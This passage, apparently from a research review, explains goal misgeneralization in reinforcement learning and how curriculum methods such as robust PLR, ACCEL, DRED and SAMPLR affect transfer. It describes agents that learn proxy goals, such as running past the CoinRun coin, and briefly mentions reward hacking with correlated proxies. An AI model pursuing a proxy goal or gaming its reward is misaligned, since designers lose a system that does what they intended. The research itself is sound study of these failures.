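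That last result is more striking in absolute numbers. The training settings imply that an ACCEL run in either cheese environment draws about 1.6 million new levels, so at the lowest share only about 16 would be distinguishing. ACCEL could store those levels, make altered copies, and train on them repeatedly. A DR agent at a share of 1 percent meets roughly 16,000 distinguishing levels in the same amount of training, yet in Cheese in the Corner it still learned to go to the corner. With 99 ordinary levels for each distinguishing one, there was little pressure to learn anything else.

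Longer training is a less demanding alternative, and it helped domain randomization (DR) a little. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1 percent of training levels were distinguishing levels, DR gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower percentages, DR still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most unsupervised environment design (UED) methods did after 200 million.

The thresholds shouldn't be applied to other tasks, because the share that DR needs depends on how easy the proxy is to learn, as well as on how often it fails. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers made the dish easier to learn by encoding its position six times in the mouse's observation and the cheese's position only once. When they encoded the dish once, every method, including DR, was fairly robust even at small shares. The extra copies made DR much worse but hardly affected the UED methods. In CoinRun,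 Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agent's choice of goal.

Replacing the regret objective with a minimax objective removed the benefit entirely. The researchers changed robust PLR and two versions of ACCEL to search for levels with the lowest return. In Cheese in the Corner, about half to four-fifths of the levels in the buffers were unsolvable, compared with 7 to 18 percent of random levels. The resulting agents did badly even on ordinary levels.

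### Where regret-based training still failed

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate of regret did worse than DR. The estimate depends on the agent having done well on a level at least once. If a mouse always spends so long collecting keys that it opens only one of three chests, its best return and its current return are the same, so its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is nearly 2. In a simple maze, a mouse may bump into the cheese by chance early in training, and one success is enough to raise the estimate later. A mouse is much less likely to open three chests quickly by chance.

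This affected ACCEL more than robust PLR. ACCEL creates new levels by editing high-scoring ones, so a misleading score can fill the buffer with unhelpful levels faster.

The exact estimate avoided the problem, but it isn't available for most tasks. To compute the best return on one Keys and Chests level, the program checked 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests, on a small grid whose rules it had in full. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) chooses levels by learnability, which needs no such calculation but has the same weakness as the practical estimate. Learnability is zero on any level where the agent always ignores the cheese, so a search based on it would skip the levels that best expose a firmly established proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* notes that nobody had tested learnability against this problem.

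Agents that passed on average could still fail when the cheese was in certain places. The researchers tested individual trained agents from Cheese in the Corner on 122 copies of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Agents trained with the more advanced methods, or with more distinguishing levels, found the cheese in more places, but some still failed to collect it from particular tiles. An exact minimax-regret policy would have no such failures, so at least these agents had not reached the policy that the second theorem describes.

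### When the proxy is right on every level in Θ

The second theorem covers every change in the distribution of levels within Θ. For this result, the researchers assume that training can use distinguishing levels once the algorithm has identified them and that the reward on those levels is correct.

Suppose the first assumption fails because Θ contains no distinguishing levels at all. In the original CoinRun training, for example, the platforms, pits and monsters varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. Let π be a policy that pursues the proxy goal optimally. On a non-distinguishing level, every such policy is also optimal for the true goal, so

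Regret(π, θ) = 0 for every θ in Θ.

A policy that pursues the true goal optimally also has zero regret on every level, so both are minimax-regret policies. Even with perfect regret estimates and an unlimited search, an adversary looking for the level where π has the highest regret would find zero everywhere, as it would with the intended policy. The two policies behave differently only outside Θ, where the intended policy collects the coin and π runs past it.

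CoinRun with a fixed coin differs from the mouse experiments with α set to 0. In the mouse experiments, levels with the cheese away from the corner belonged to Θ, so the guarantee covered them, but the generator never drew them. The training methods failed because they had no way to reach those levels, and a better search would solve that problem. It would not solve the problem in CoinRun, where the test is a new-feature level because it breaks a link between cue and goal that the parameters never varied.

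Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous if two goals have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. In such an environment, a training method that could produce any agent capable on those distributions could produce one that pursues the unintended goal elsewhere and performs very poorly by the intended measure. The paper is mainly about whether an AI system reports its beliefs honestly, but this result applies to any goal.

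The proof assumes that the training method favors no capable agent over another, but real methods do, because networks learn some features more easily than others. This bias may happen to favor the intended goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied it directly by training 108 agents to find objects of a given shape and color in small mazes, some with one target and some with two in succession. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, including shapes and colors it had never trained on.

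A simple ranking of the objects predicted which of two an agent would pick more often, and it was right for about 90 percent of the pairs not used to fit it. Shape usually mattered more than color, and preferences from the first round of training persisted after the second. A model with a few fitted parameters predicted these preferences from an agent's training history alone, even for types of history not used to fit it.

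That is encouraging for forecasting what an agent will do outside Θ, but the bias may differ in another experiment. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, favoring color over shape. Neither choice is a mistake under the training reward, because the goal in training was always both yellow and a line. If the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, training needed a level with a line of another color.

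The second assumption can fail even when Θ is rich enough. A programmer who has always seen the cheese in the corner might write a reward for reaching the corner. A regret-maximizing adversary would then look for mazes where the cheese is elsewhere and the mouse stops to eat it, and training would teach the mouse to ignore cheese more reliably. Worst-case training strengthens whatever behavior the reward function favors, including behavior favored because of its errors in rare cases. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) addresses the problem of a reward that is only correlated with what the designer wants, and shows that its version of robust training is equivalent to ordinary training with an added penalty.

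### Letting the goal vary

The most direct reply is to vary what was fixed, and the variation doesn't have to cover every case. In its replication of the CoinRun experiment, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level. The agent then collected coins anywhere in the level, even far outside that range. But Langosco and colleagues found that maze agents kept using location as a proxy until the cheese could appear in a fairly large region around the corner.

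An extra experiment in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* made the distinguishing levels both rare and limited in variety. The cheese was usually in the corner, and on the few distinguishing levels it could appear only within a small square around the corner. The tests put it anywhere in the maze. DR agents did badly for every size of square. The UED methods trained more often on the rare levels and in some cases learned to find the cheese across the whole maze. Most of the test positions were outside the range seen in training, so the theorem does not guarantee this success. The successful agents had practiced enough on the distinguishing levels to learn a rule that happened to work beyond that range.

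Edits can also supply levels that the generator leaves out. In one version of ACCEL, the last edit moved the cheese to a random tile, or switched between scarce keys and scarce chests. This version prevented goal misgeneralization even when the original generator produced no distinguishing levels. It worked because a designer who knew that the cheese could move had written an edit to move it. The designer would need the same knowledge to vary the cheese's position in the generator, but doesn't have to know which proxy the agent is likely to learn, or how often levels should break it.

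A designer might instead discover the proxy by inspecting the policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees, which a person can read. On a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner, the tree showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal, and tests with the goal and hazards moved confirmed this. The agent got stuck, which may reflect a lack of skill as much as a wrong goal. Reading a tree is practical on a small grid, but a neural network that plays from images is much harder to read.

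### Asking for help

If the designer can't list the relevant variation in advance, the agent could stop and ask for help when something looks unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent with the coin always at the end of the level, and another, the expert, with the coin in random places. They then tested the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, where it could hand over individual decisions to the expert.

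In the simplest methods, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take. This beat never asking, even when requests were rare. But the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. It was seldom unsure when it met the coin in the middle of the level, although the coin's position was the only thing that had changed. Asking for help at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some requests came early enough to be useful. A separate anomaly detector, applied to the agent's internal features, did only about as well as random requests.

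The researchers trained two decision rules directly on the test levels to see how much better a strategy could be. Both did far better than any practical method, and the difference between the two rules suggests why those methods failed. The rule given the game screen asked for help 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule given only the first agent's internal features asked 6.1 percent of the time when the coin was present and 13.4 percent when it was absent. It tended to ask near ledges, where coins often were, and seemed to have no information about the coin itself.

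Trinh and colleagues conclude that the first agent's network probably doesn't represent the coin at all. Moving right was always enough in training, so nothing rewarded the network for tracking the coin. If that is correct, the same gap in Θ that lets an agent learn the wrong goal also leaves it without the information needed to detect the problem. An alarm based on the agent's own uncertainty would then be weakest when the agent has learned the wrong goal.

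Another approach lets the agent keep learning after deployment. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent that continued to learn on the test levels, without reward information, generalized to the intended goal. This is not zero-shot transfer, because the agent adapts to the new levels, and it requires a setting where mistakes made while adapting are tolerable.

Later work on asking for help has not found a dependable method. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand control to an expert and when to take it back, in 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and all of them fell well short of a rule trained on the test conditions. Their agents also always had access to an expert who already knew how to handle the new levels, which a designer can't count on.

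## Why does transfer happen where no theorem promises it?

Some agents solved mazes far larger than any in their training, and others drove much of the way around circuits that their track generator could not produce. The minimax-regret theorems don't cover such levels, so they can't explain these results. The candidate explanations are compatible, but they fit different parts of the evidence and lead to different expectations about levels with new features.

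### Familiar views in an unfamiliar maze

An agent with a small field of view sees a large maze one patch at a time, and many of these patches resemble patches of its training mazes. The racing cars and the drone also received only local information about their tracks.

Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, measured how much the view matters by training agents on the same levels with different views. In their version of Zelda, the character has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding monsters. In Solarfox, a spaceship collects gems. The agents trained on five levels of each game. These are the win rates:

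| View | Zelda, training | Zelda, new levels | Solarfox, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole level, fixed | 77% | 0.4% | 49% |
| Whole level, centred on the character | 79% | 1% | 86% |
| Centred and cropped | 67% | 5% | 91% |
| Centred, cropped and rotated | 66% | 22% | 86% |

In Zelda, the agents with the fixed view had mostly memorized the five training levels. Agents with a cropped view that turned with the character did slightly worse in training but much better on new levels. In Solarfox, the improvement came mainly from centring the view on the character. In Boulder Dash, no view raised the win rate on new levels above 1 percent.

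But a small view doesn't prevent memorizing. In a simplified Zelda, the key and door were always on the left in training and on the right in testing. The agents kept going left even when cropping and rotation should have hidden which way left was, because they could work it out from the pixels of the rotated character. Ye and colleagues had to replace the character with a plain square to remove this clue. The UED maze agents have a similar clue, since they receive the direction they are facing as a number.

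An agent with memory can also recognize a level from its own movements. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) trained such an agent on 128 mazes in which it saw only its own position. It solved the training mazes 85 percent of the time but did no better than a random policy on new ones. Memorizing levels is harder in UED because the generator keeps supplying new ones.

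The resemblance between patches must also be loose. The five-by-five view down a straight corridor contains ten wall tiles and four open ones besides the agent's own. Away from the border, 25 random block placements produce that exact view about once in 4 billion, so a run of 250 million steps would probably never include it. With 50 placements, the chance is about one in 5 million. Yet robust PLR agents trained with 25 blocks often solved the Labyrinth. Their networks must have responded to parts of the view that are common in any random maze, such as a wall on one side and an opening ahead.

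Local views also cannot explain why some training methods transfer better than others, because every method in a comparison gives the agent the same view.

### A rule that works at any size

The best agents seem to have learned a wall-following procedure. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* reports that robust PLR agents approximately follow the right-hand wall. The successful ACCEL agents roughly follow the left-hand wall.

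An agent can follow the right-hand wall by turning right whenever the tile on its right is open, otherwise going straight if possible, and otherwise turning left. To do this, it needs to see only the three neighbouring tiles and needs very little memory. If it turns and steps in separate actions, it has to remember that it has just turned right, because the passage it came from is now on its right and it would otherwise turn again.

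In a maze without loops, all the walls connect to the border, so a walker who keeps one hand on the wall eventually traces the entire outline. The walker goes along every passage once in each direction and returns to the start. If the maze has n open tiles, the full tour takes 2(n − 1) steps, plus turns. This holds for a maze of any size, so wall-following would explain transfer from small mazes to large ones.

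This explanation also gives a rough prediction. The 101 by 101 maze has four times as many open tiles as the 51 by 51 maze. If the agent is equally likely to lose the wall at every tile and doesn't run out of time, ACCEL's success rate should fall from 53 percent on the smaller maze to about 0.53⁴, or 8 percent, on the larger one, which matches the measured rate. The match may be partly luck, since the same calculation predicts less than 1 percent for robust PLR, whose measured rate was 4 percent. One skilled agent among five training runs could account for that difference.

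With loops, the argument fails. Here the agent starts at S, facing right, and # marks a block:

```
+-----------+
| . . . . . |
| . # # # . |
| . # G # . |
| . # . # . |
| . S . . . |
+-----------+
```

The blocks around the goal G don't touch the border. A right-hand follower keeps its hand on the border, so it walks past the gap, returns to S after 16 steps and circles forever. A left-hand follower keeps its hand on the inner wall, so it turns in at the gap and reaches the goal in three steps. Adding a block in the middle of the corridor on the left joins the inner wall to the border and removes the loop. The right-hand follower then also reaches the goal, after 25 steps.

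A real agent would probably see the goal through this gap and leave the wall. A fair test needs a larger enclosure, such as a ring of blocks seven tiles on each side, with one gap, centred in the usual 13 by 13 area. An agent walking along the border could not see a goal at the centre of the ring. The ring takes 23 blocks, which fits every block budget, so the level is inside Θ, though unlikely, and worst-case training should in principle prepare the agent for it.

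The reports of wall-following come from observing how trained agents move, not from tests with detached goals. But the agents can't be following walls strictly, because random training mazes are full of isolated blocks, and a strict follower that was following one of them would circle it forever. Every level in the 25-block space has loops, so robust PLR agents learned the habit where it wasn't guaranteed to work.

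*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) reports a closely related test on a different kind of network, which takes a picture of the whole maze and learns from examples to draw the shortest route. These networks can repeat their internal calculation more times on harder mazes. One that had trained only on loop-free 9 by 9 mazes solved all 100 of the 99 by 99 mazes in the test. Adding loops sharply reduced its accuracy, and extra calculation did not help.

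This network's errors suggest that it had learned a method like dead-end filling, a standard method that repeatedly blocks off dead ends until only the route is left. Dead-end filling fails when a maze has loops, because a loop has no dead end to fill. The network's answers matched this method's, including its mistakes, on 98.8 percent of 143,000 mazes.

Even so, the network did not match dead-end filling on every kind of maze. In all its training mazes, the starting point was a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues let the route start anywhere, the network's accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes dropped from 100 to 72 percent, although dead-end filling solves those mazes too. Success on much larger mazes is therefore weak evidence that an agent can cope with other changes, even ones that look trivial.

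### Levels that look alike but need different routes

ACCEL's edits make memorization less useful to an agent. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* shows three levels descended from the same maze. The agent's first view is similar in each, but the goal is on the left in one, beyond a blocked left-hand path in another, and in a different direction in the third. The same opening moves will fail in at least one level, so the agent has to explore. Other edits change the scenery but not the best route, which teaches the agent to ignore irrelevant details.

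This explanation can account for differences between training methods. Replacing ACCEL's edits with new random levels made transfer worse, although ACCEL's mazes also had more blocks. A smaller lava-grid experiment in the same paper bears on variety more directly. It compared a buffer of 4,000 levels with one of 10,000 that also took in new random levels. In the smaller buffer, a larger share of the high-regret levels came from ten ancestors, and the agent trained on it did clearly worse on test levels with ten lava tiles. Both buffers favored levels with high estimated regret, so the difference suggests that variety helps transfer, though buffer size may matter in other ways.

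Training the editor to make edits that raised the regret estimate did not help. The average success rate was 74 percent, against 79 percent with random edits, a difference within the margin of error.

More variety can also make some kinds of transfer worse. Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9 by 9 mazes, a few of which had loops. Even a very small number of loops greatly improved accuracy across all the test mazes, but the networks became worse at scaling up to larger mazes, perhaps because dead-end filling no longer fitted the training data and the networks learned nothing equally general to replace it.

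### Where training leaves the choice open

When two policies differ only outside Θ, the one a learner reaches depends on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. This bias comes from the network's design, the form of its input, the training algorithm and the random starting weights.

The choice between left and right is an example. Mirroring the maze leaves its parameter space and reward unchanged, so neither hand has an advantage in training. Which one an agent favors must depend on chance or on some asymmetry in the network or its input. The choice doesn't affect success in a loop-free maze with enough time, but in the small maze above it determines whether the agent ever reaches the goal.

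Knutson and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they trained several kinds of network on the same data. After training on loop-free mazes only, one design was best at larger mazes and another was best at mazes with loops. Once the training data included some loops, both designs did about equally well. The network's design mattered most for changes that the training mazes didn't cover.

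However, we can't predict what an agent will do just by attributing transfer to inductive bias. In the Labyrinth, changing only the random seed could turn success into failure. A designer can influence the bias, as Ye and colleagues did by changing the view, but has to guess which kind of novelty to prepare for.

### Does regret reward looking before choosing?

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that a better bias cannot fully solve the problem, because ordinary training also has the wrong objective. A finite set of training levels leaves the agent uncertain about how new levels work. Even if it can see everything on the screen, it does not know which of several possible environments it is in. The researchers call this an epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" refers to the limits of the agent's knowledge. They prove that, if the assumed probabilities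 are right, a policy's expected return in this POMDP equals its expected return at test time.

In their example, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows, which works 95 percent of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. With enough practice, it reads every training map perfectly, so ordinary training teaches it to rely on maps. If it misreads 20 percent of new maps, looking through the windows would have worked better, although that was never the best choice in training.

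Memory helps for the same reason. In another of their tasks, an agent keeps guessing what kind of clothing a picture shows until it gets it right, and loses a point for each wrong guess. Suppose the picture has an 80 percent chance of being a shirt and a 20 percent chance of being a coat, given the evidence. An agent that always says "shirt" will never get it right if the picture shows a coat. Without memory, the best policy is to guess at random, in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities. This agent says "shirt" two-thirds of the time and averages 0.8 wrong guesses. An agent that remembers its failed guess can say "shirt" first and then "coat", which averages 0.2 wrong guesses.

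Regret-based training rewards this kind of caution only in some cases. If the robot can read every map in Θ, looking through windows has a regret of 0.05 and map-reading has none, so minimax regret favors the habit that will fail later. But if Θ includes two zoos with identical maps and the otters in different places, a map-reader must fail at least half the time in one of them. Its regret is then high, so the curriculum would keep selecting these zoos until the robot learned to look. ACCEL's look-alike mazes have a similar effect. The agent learns to gather information about things that vary in Θ and can't be seen at first.

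Learning to explore seems to carry over well. On a benchmark maze game with 200 training levels, Zisselman and colleagues trained some agents to visit as many different places as possible and others to reach the goal. The explorers scored only 1.7 percent lower on new mazes than on training mazes, while the goal-seekers scored 38.8 percent lower. The researchers then had ten goal-seeking agents vote on each move, with the exploring agent taking over for a few steps if fewer than six agreed. This combination solved 83 percent of new mazes, compared with 56 percent for ordinary training and 66 percent for a method by Ghosh and colleagues that trains several agents to agree with one another. When random moves replaced the exploring agent, the rate was 62 percent, so the benefit came from organized exploration.

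Zisselman and colleagues list the original version of PLR at 55 percent, no better than ordinary training. This is weak evidence about regret, because that version scores levels by prediction error and could replay only the same 200 mazes. In the UED mazes, the agent can't see most of the level, so it has to search for the goal however it was trained. Having to search may explain a good part of the transfer, including that of the DR agents.

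### Locked doors and wet roads

These explanations mostly cover larger or more complicated arrangements of familiar things, and they give less reason to expect transfer to new features. If an agent succeeds because its views are familiar, a new feature that doesn't change the view is especially dangerous. From above, a wet road may look the same as a dry one, so the car would brake as late as it does on a dry one. Fog does change the view, and the network's response then depends on its inductive bias.

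A learned procedure should still work after any change that preserves the conditions it depends on. For example, a wall-following agent that treated a locked door as wall would still find a goal on the near side of the door. If the goal was behind the door, the agent would circle the accessible part of the maze, walk past the key and return to where it started, even if it had trained on many more wall layouts.

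Training on varied levels should help an agent with a new feature only to the extent that the feature requires skills the agent already practiced on those levels. ACCEL's low success rate on stairs, after training on stumps and pits, is consistent with this, although the stairs may simply have been hard.

Inductive bias alone gives no general rule for predicting transfer, but a designer can look for its influence by training several agents and checking where they disagree. Disagreement would show that training had not determined what to do there. Agreement would be less informative, since agents with the same network architecture and the same gap in their training can all make the same mistake. The CoinRun agent that ignored the coin seldom showed uncertainty when it passed one.

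An agent that has learned to explore might do better at the locked door, because it would try something else after failing to get through. But in the standard maze it has never had a reason to pick anything up, so it might search every corridor without trying the key. Exploring can also be harmful where mistakes have serious consequences. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that the voting agents should also estimate how bad each action could be and rule out the dangerous ones. But those estimates would come from the same training levels, so a driving agent trained only on dry roads would have no experience to teach it that braking late on a wet road is dangerous.

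## Can the designer widen the space or learn it from data?

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* warns that transfer depends on the choice of parameters, and notes that this applies to all reinforcement learning, not just UED. Every simulator leaves something fixed, and listing the parameters at least lets people see and question the choice.

The designer can build a far larger parameter space by hand, fit one to examples of the levels that matter, or use a generative model to write the levels.

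### A universe of games

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) varied the goal as well as the layout in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. Their simulator, XLand, generates three-dimensional landscapes with movable objects and up to three players. A player's goal combines simple facts about the scene with "and", "or" and "not". In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is to stay out of sight. A player earns a point for every time step on which its goal holds. The researchers count more than 10³⁷ different two-player games in XLand, each playable in a huge number of landscapes.

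The agent receives its goal as part of its observation, so a new goal is a new sentence in a language it has trained on. This makes the task easier than in CoinRun, where the agent had to work out from rewards alone that the coin mattered.

After training on about 700,000 games, the agent could play Capture the Flag, which the researchers had kept out of training. But the goal language can express Capture the Flag, so it is an unlikely level rather than one with a new feature.

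The main test set had 1,678 combinations of game and landscape, each with seven different co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. There were also 42 hand-designed tasks. The agent scored some reward on every evaluation task that people could solve, though one rewarded step out of 900 was enough to meet this standard. Stooke and colleagues compared agents across the lower half of the score distribution. They had considered judging agents by their worst task, but an impossible task gives every agent the same worst score, as a sealed maze does under maximin.

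In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team also varied the rules of the world. One rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube whenever the two come near each other. A task can hide such rules, so the team's agent, AdA, has to experiment. It gets several attempts at a task and remembers the earlier ones, although its network no longer changes. The team calls only the first attempt "zero-shot". Extra attempts raised the score above the zero-shot score on more than 80 percent of 1,000 held-out tasks.

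This version of XLand has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, of which the training pool contained 25 billion. Agents trained with a pool of 200 million did worse, especially on the tasks where scores were lowest. Picking tasks with a variant of robust PLR worked much better than uniform sampling, as did a simpler filter that compared the agent's score on a task with the score for doing nothing. Each comparison used one training run per method because the team had seen little variation between runs.

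People could solve a hand-designed task called Spacer Tool, but AdA couldn't. The task requires using one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. AdA therefore failed because it hardly ever encountered tool use among so many other things to practice, not because the space excluded it.

### Random machines

In XLand the agent always has the same kind of body, whereas *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) also varies the body. Each level of its two-dimensional physics simulator consists of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The agent operates every motor and thruster in the level, so it may drive a car in one level and move a robot's legs in the next. It always has to make a green shape touch a blue one without letting the green shape touch anything red.

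The generator assembles levels at random and rejects any that are solved when the agent does nothing. Many of the remaining levels are impossible, and there is no quick way to identify them. The main experiments used SFL, which keeps only levels that the agent sometimes solves. After 5 billion training steps, the agents attempted 74 handmade levels, including a pinball table, a lunar lander and copies of standard simulated robots. The random generator could in principle have produced all of these, so they test how agents handle levels that are unlikely but still within the generator's range.

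Zero-shot performance depended on the size of the level. The agents solved most of the small hand-made levels and some of the medium ones. On the large levels, which can have up to 12 polygons and six joints, progress was slow and uneven. Agents trained with DR on large levels did worse there than a random policy. The researchers suggest that a larger share of random levels is impossible at that size, so the agents get less useful practice.

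The agents learned something general about movement. Matthews and colleagues put an unreachable target at the top of the level and measured whether the agent moved underneath it. An agent trained on random medium levels did this very well with a hand-designed car and a thruster-driven body, slightly less well with a snake, and only to some extent with 2,000 randomly assembled bodies.

The agent trained on random medium levels needed further training for most of the large levels, so the researchers trained a copy of it on each one. This usually worked better than starting from scratch. On hard versions of the hopper and the two-legged walker, the pretrained agent failed at first but became competent with more training, while agents that started from scratch did not succeed consistently. On one level with thrusters and large obstacles, pretraining slowed learning.

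In the Car-Ramp level, a car has to back away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this level never reached the target in a billion steps. A general agent that had never seen the level solved it about 5 percent of the time, which gave it enough successes to learn from, and a little extra training made it reliable. However, only two of the 74 levels were solvable with general training but unsolved without it, and the Car-Ramp test used a pretrained agent from a single run.

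Enlarging the space also changed which training methods worked. In Kinetix, SFL beat DR at every size, but PLR and ACCEL were no better than DR on the medium and large levels. Matthews and colleagues conclude that established UED methods tend to fail in much more diverse spaces.

The ranking is different again in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* reports these success rates on hand-designed levels:

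| Sokoban level | DR | SFL | PLR | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 46% | 83% |
| 9 | 0% | 0% | 65% | 81% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 29% |
| 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

PLR and ACCEL, which had no advantage over DR in Kinetix, were far ahead of both DR and SFL here.

*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) extends UED to pairs of a task and a level in a grid world. The trained agents failed almost every attempt at many of its hand-designed test problems. In the largest maze, the best of four training methods solved a problem with a blue ball 20 percent of the time, and none ever solved the versions with a blue key or a blue square. Training on a space that includes both tasks and layouts may therefore not produce an agent that can handle most of the combinations.

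### Fitting the space to example levels

A huge space may contain the levels a designer cares about along with many others that teach the wrong lesson. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a grid world where the agent sees only the adjacent tiles and must find a goal. In the levels that matter, moss tends to be near the goal and lava far from it, so a good agent searches where there is moss. The simulator can also generate levels with lava beside the goal and moss far away. An adversary has reason to choose these levels because they are hard for an agent that follows moss, but training on them makes moss useless as a clue.

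Data-regularized environment design (DRED) starts from 512 example levels. It trains a variational autoencoder on these levels, as CLUTR does on race tracks. To make a new level, DRED picks two examples, blends their compressed forms and decodes the result. The new level usually preserves the relationship between moss, lava and goal. DRED adds it to the buffer if the agent has solved it at least once and its score is high enough. Early in training, the agent practices mostly on the original levels, and generated levels become more common later.

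An agent that practiced only on the examples could memorize them. *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, a post by the same research group, explains that minimax regret doesn't prevent this, because an agent that knows the best route through each example has zero regret on all of them, however badly it does on new levels. According to the post, closing the gap between training and test performance can take more than 10,000 levels even in simple domains, and few designers have that many examples.

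Garcin and colleagues ran five seeds of each method and compared DRED with DR, robust PLR, ACCEL and methods restricted to the 512 examples:

| Test levels | DRED's result relative to the next best method |
|---|---|
| 2,048 new levels of the same kind | 1.2 times the return |
| 448 edge cases, which the examples almost never contain | about twice the success rate |
| 216 mazes with nine times the area | about three times as many solved |

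Fitting the space to data also helped on the larger mazes, which are outside the range of sizes in the data. The UED baselines did about equally badly on the examples and on new levels, so their problem was having trained on the wrong kind of level rather than memorization.

Part of the gain came from returning to the examples. Garcin and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with ACCEL's random edits but kept the gradual change from examples to new levels. This version beat every method except the full DRED. When they started ACCEL from the same 512 levels but let it favor high-scoring edited levels right away, it soon drifted from the target and did much worse.

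DRED assumes that the examples are representative and show every feature that matters. If one deployment level in a thousand has a locked door, there is a 60 percent chance that none of 512 random examples has one. The generator then could not learn what a door is. The examples in this experiment also came from a program that followed the moss-and-lava rule exactly. Garcin and colleagues hope to use data from real buildings and city maps, but they note that such collections are much smaller than those for text or images.

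### Hidden facts and their odds

Even if Θ contains the right levels, an adversary can leave the agent with false beliefs about how common they are. This matters when the agent can't observe something directly and has to act on how likely it is.

Suppose an agent must guess whether a hidden coin shows heads or tails. In deployment, the coin shows heads 90 percent of the time. Before guessing, the agent consults a detector that is right 80 percent of the time. A correct guess earns 1 and a wrong guess earns 0. In training, a regret-maximizing adversary chooses the side. If the agent always guessed heads, the adversary would always choose tails. The agent therefore does best to follow the detector, which gives it a regret of 0.2 whether the coin shows heads or tails. Suppose the adversary chooses each side half the time.

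| | In deployment | Under the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Share of coins showing heads | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of heads when the detector reads "tails" | 69% | 20% |
| Success rate if the agent follows the detector | 80% | 80% |
| Success rate if the agent always guesses heads | 90% | 50% |

In deployment, the agent should guess heads even when the detector reads "tails", because heads are so much more common that most "tails" readings are mistakes. But the agent has learned to guess tails, because its training made tails common.

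*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) proposes a correction called SAMPLR, based on robust PLR. SAMPLR keeps the curriculum's choice of level but changes what the agent learns from it. At each step, it resamples the hidden facts from their true probabilities, given everything the agent has observed so far, and simulates the agent's action under those facts. The agent then learns from the resulting reward and next state.

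In the coin game, the adversary can still choose a tails coin, and the detector may read "tails". SAMPLR redraws the coin before rewarding the guess, and after a "tails" reading the new coin is heads 69 percent of the time. The agent therefore learns to guess heads, which earns more on average. The curriculum still affects how often the agent practices each situation. The detector reads "tails" in 26 percent of natural games but in half of the adversary's games, so the agent gets almost twice as much practice with the misleading reading.

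Jiang and colleagues tested a similar choice at the end of a series of rooms. The agent could eat an apple, which was correct 70 percent of the time and worth 3 points when correct, or a banana, which was correct 30 percent of the time and worth 10. The banana is the better choice because it averages 3 points, against 2.1 for the apple. Robust PLR kept changing which fruit was correct, and its agents did worst. DR used the right odds, but its agents struggled to get through the rooms and averaged about 1 point. When the curriculum could choose the rooms but the correct fruit was drawn at its true odds, the agent learned to get through more rooms and to eat the banana.

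A harder test put invisible black ice on the racing tracks. The car can't accelerate or brake on an icy piece of road. In training, each track had its own rate of ice, averaging about 6 percent of the road, and only about one random track in 2,000 had more than 40 percent. The researchers then tested the agents on the Formula 1 circuits. The "redraw only" column is for robust PLR with the ice always drawn from its true odds, so that the curriculum controls only the shape of the track. These are average returns over ten runs:

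| Ice on the test circuits | DR | Robust PLR | Redraw only | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True odds | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of the road | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR did best at every fixed rate of ice and lost almost no performance under the true odds of ice. Robust PLR did worst throughout because its curriculum gave the agent too little practice on ice, not because the adversary made the agent too cautious. Cars earn more reward on dry tracks, which raises the regret estimates there, so the curriculum favored those tracks.

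These results also show what a designer can gain by adding the right parameter. Ice would have been a new feature in the original racing game. In this version, even a very icy road is just an unlikely level, and a curriculum can find it. The shapes of the circuits are still outside the parameter space.

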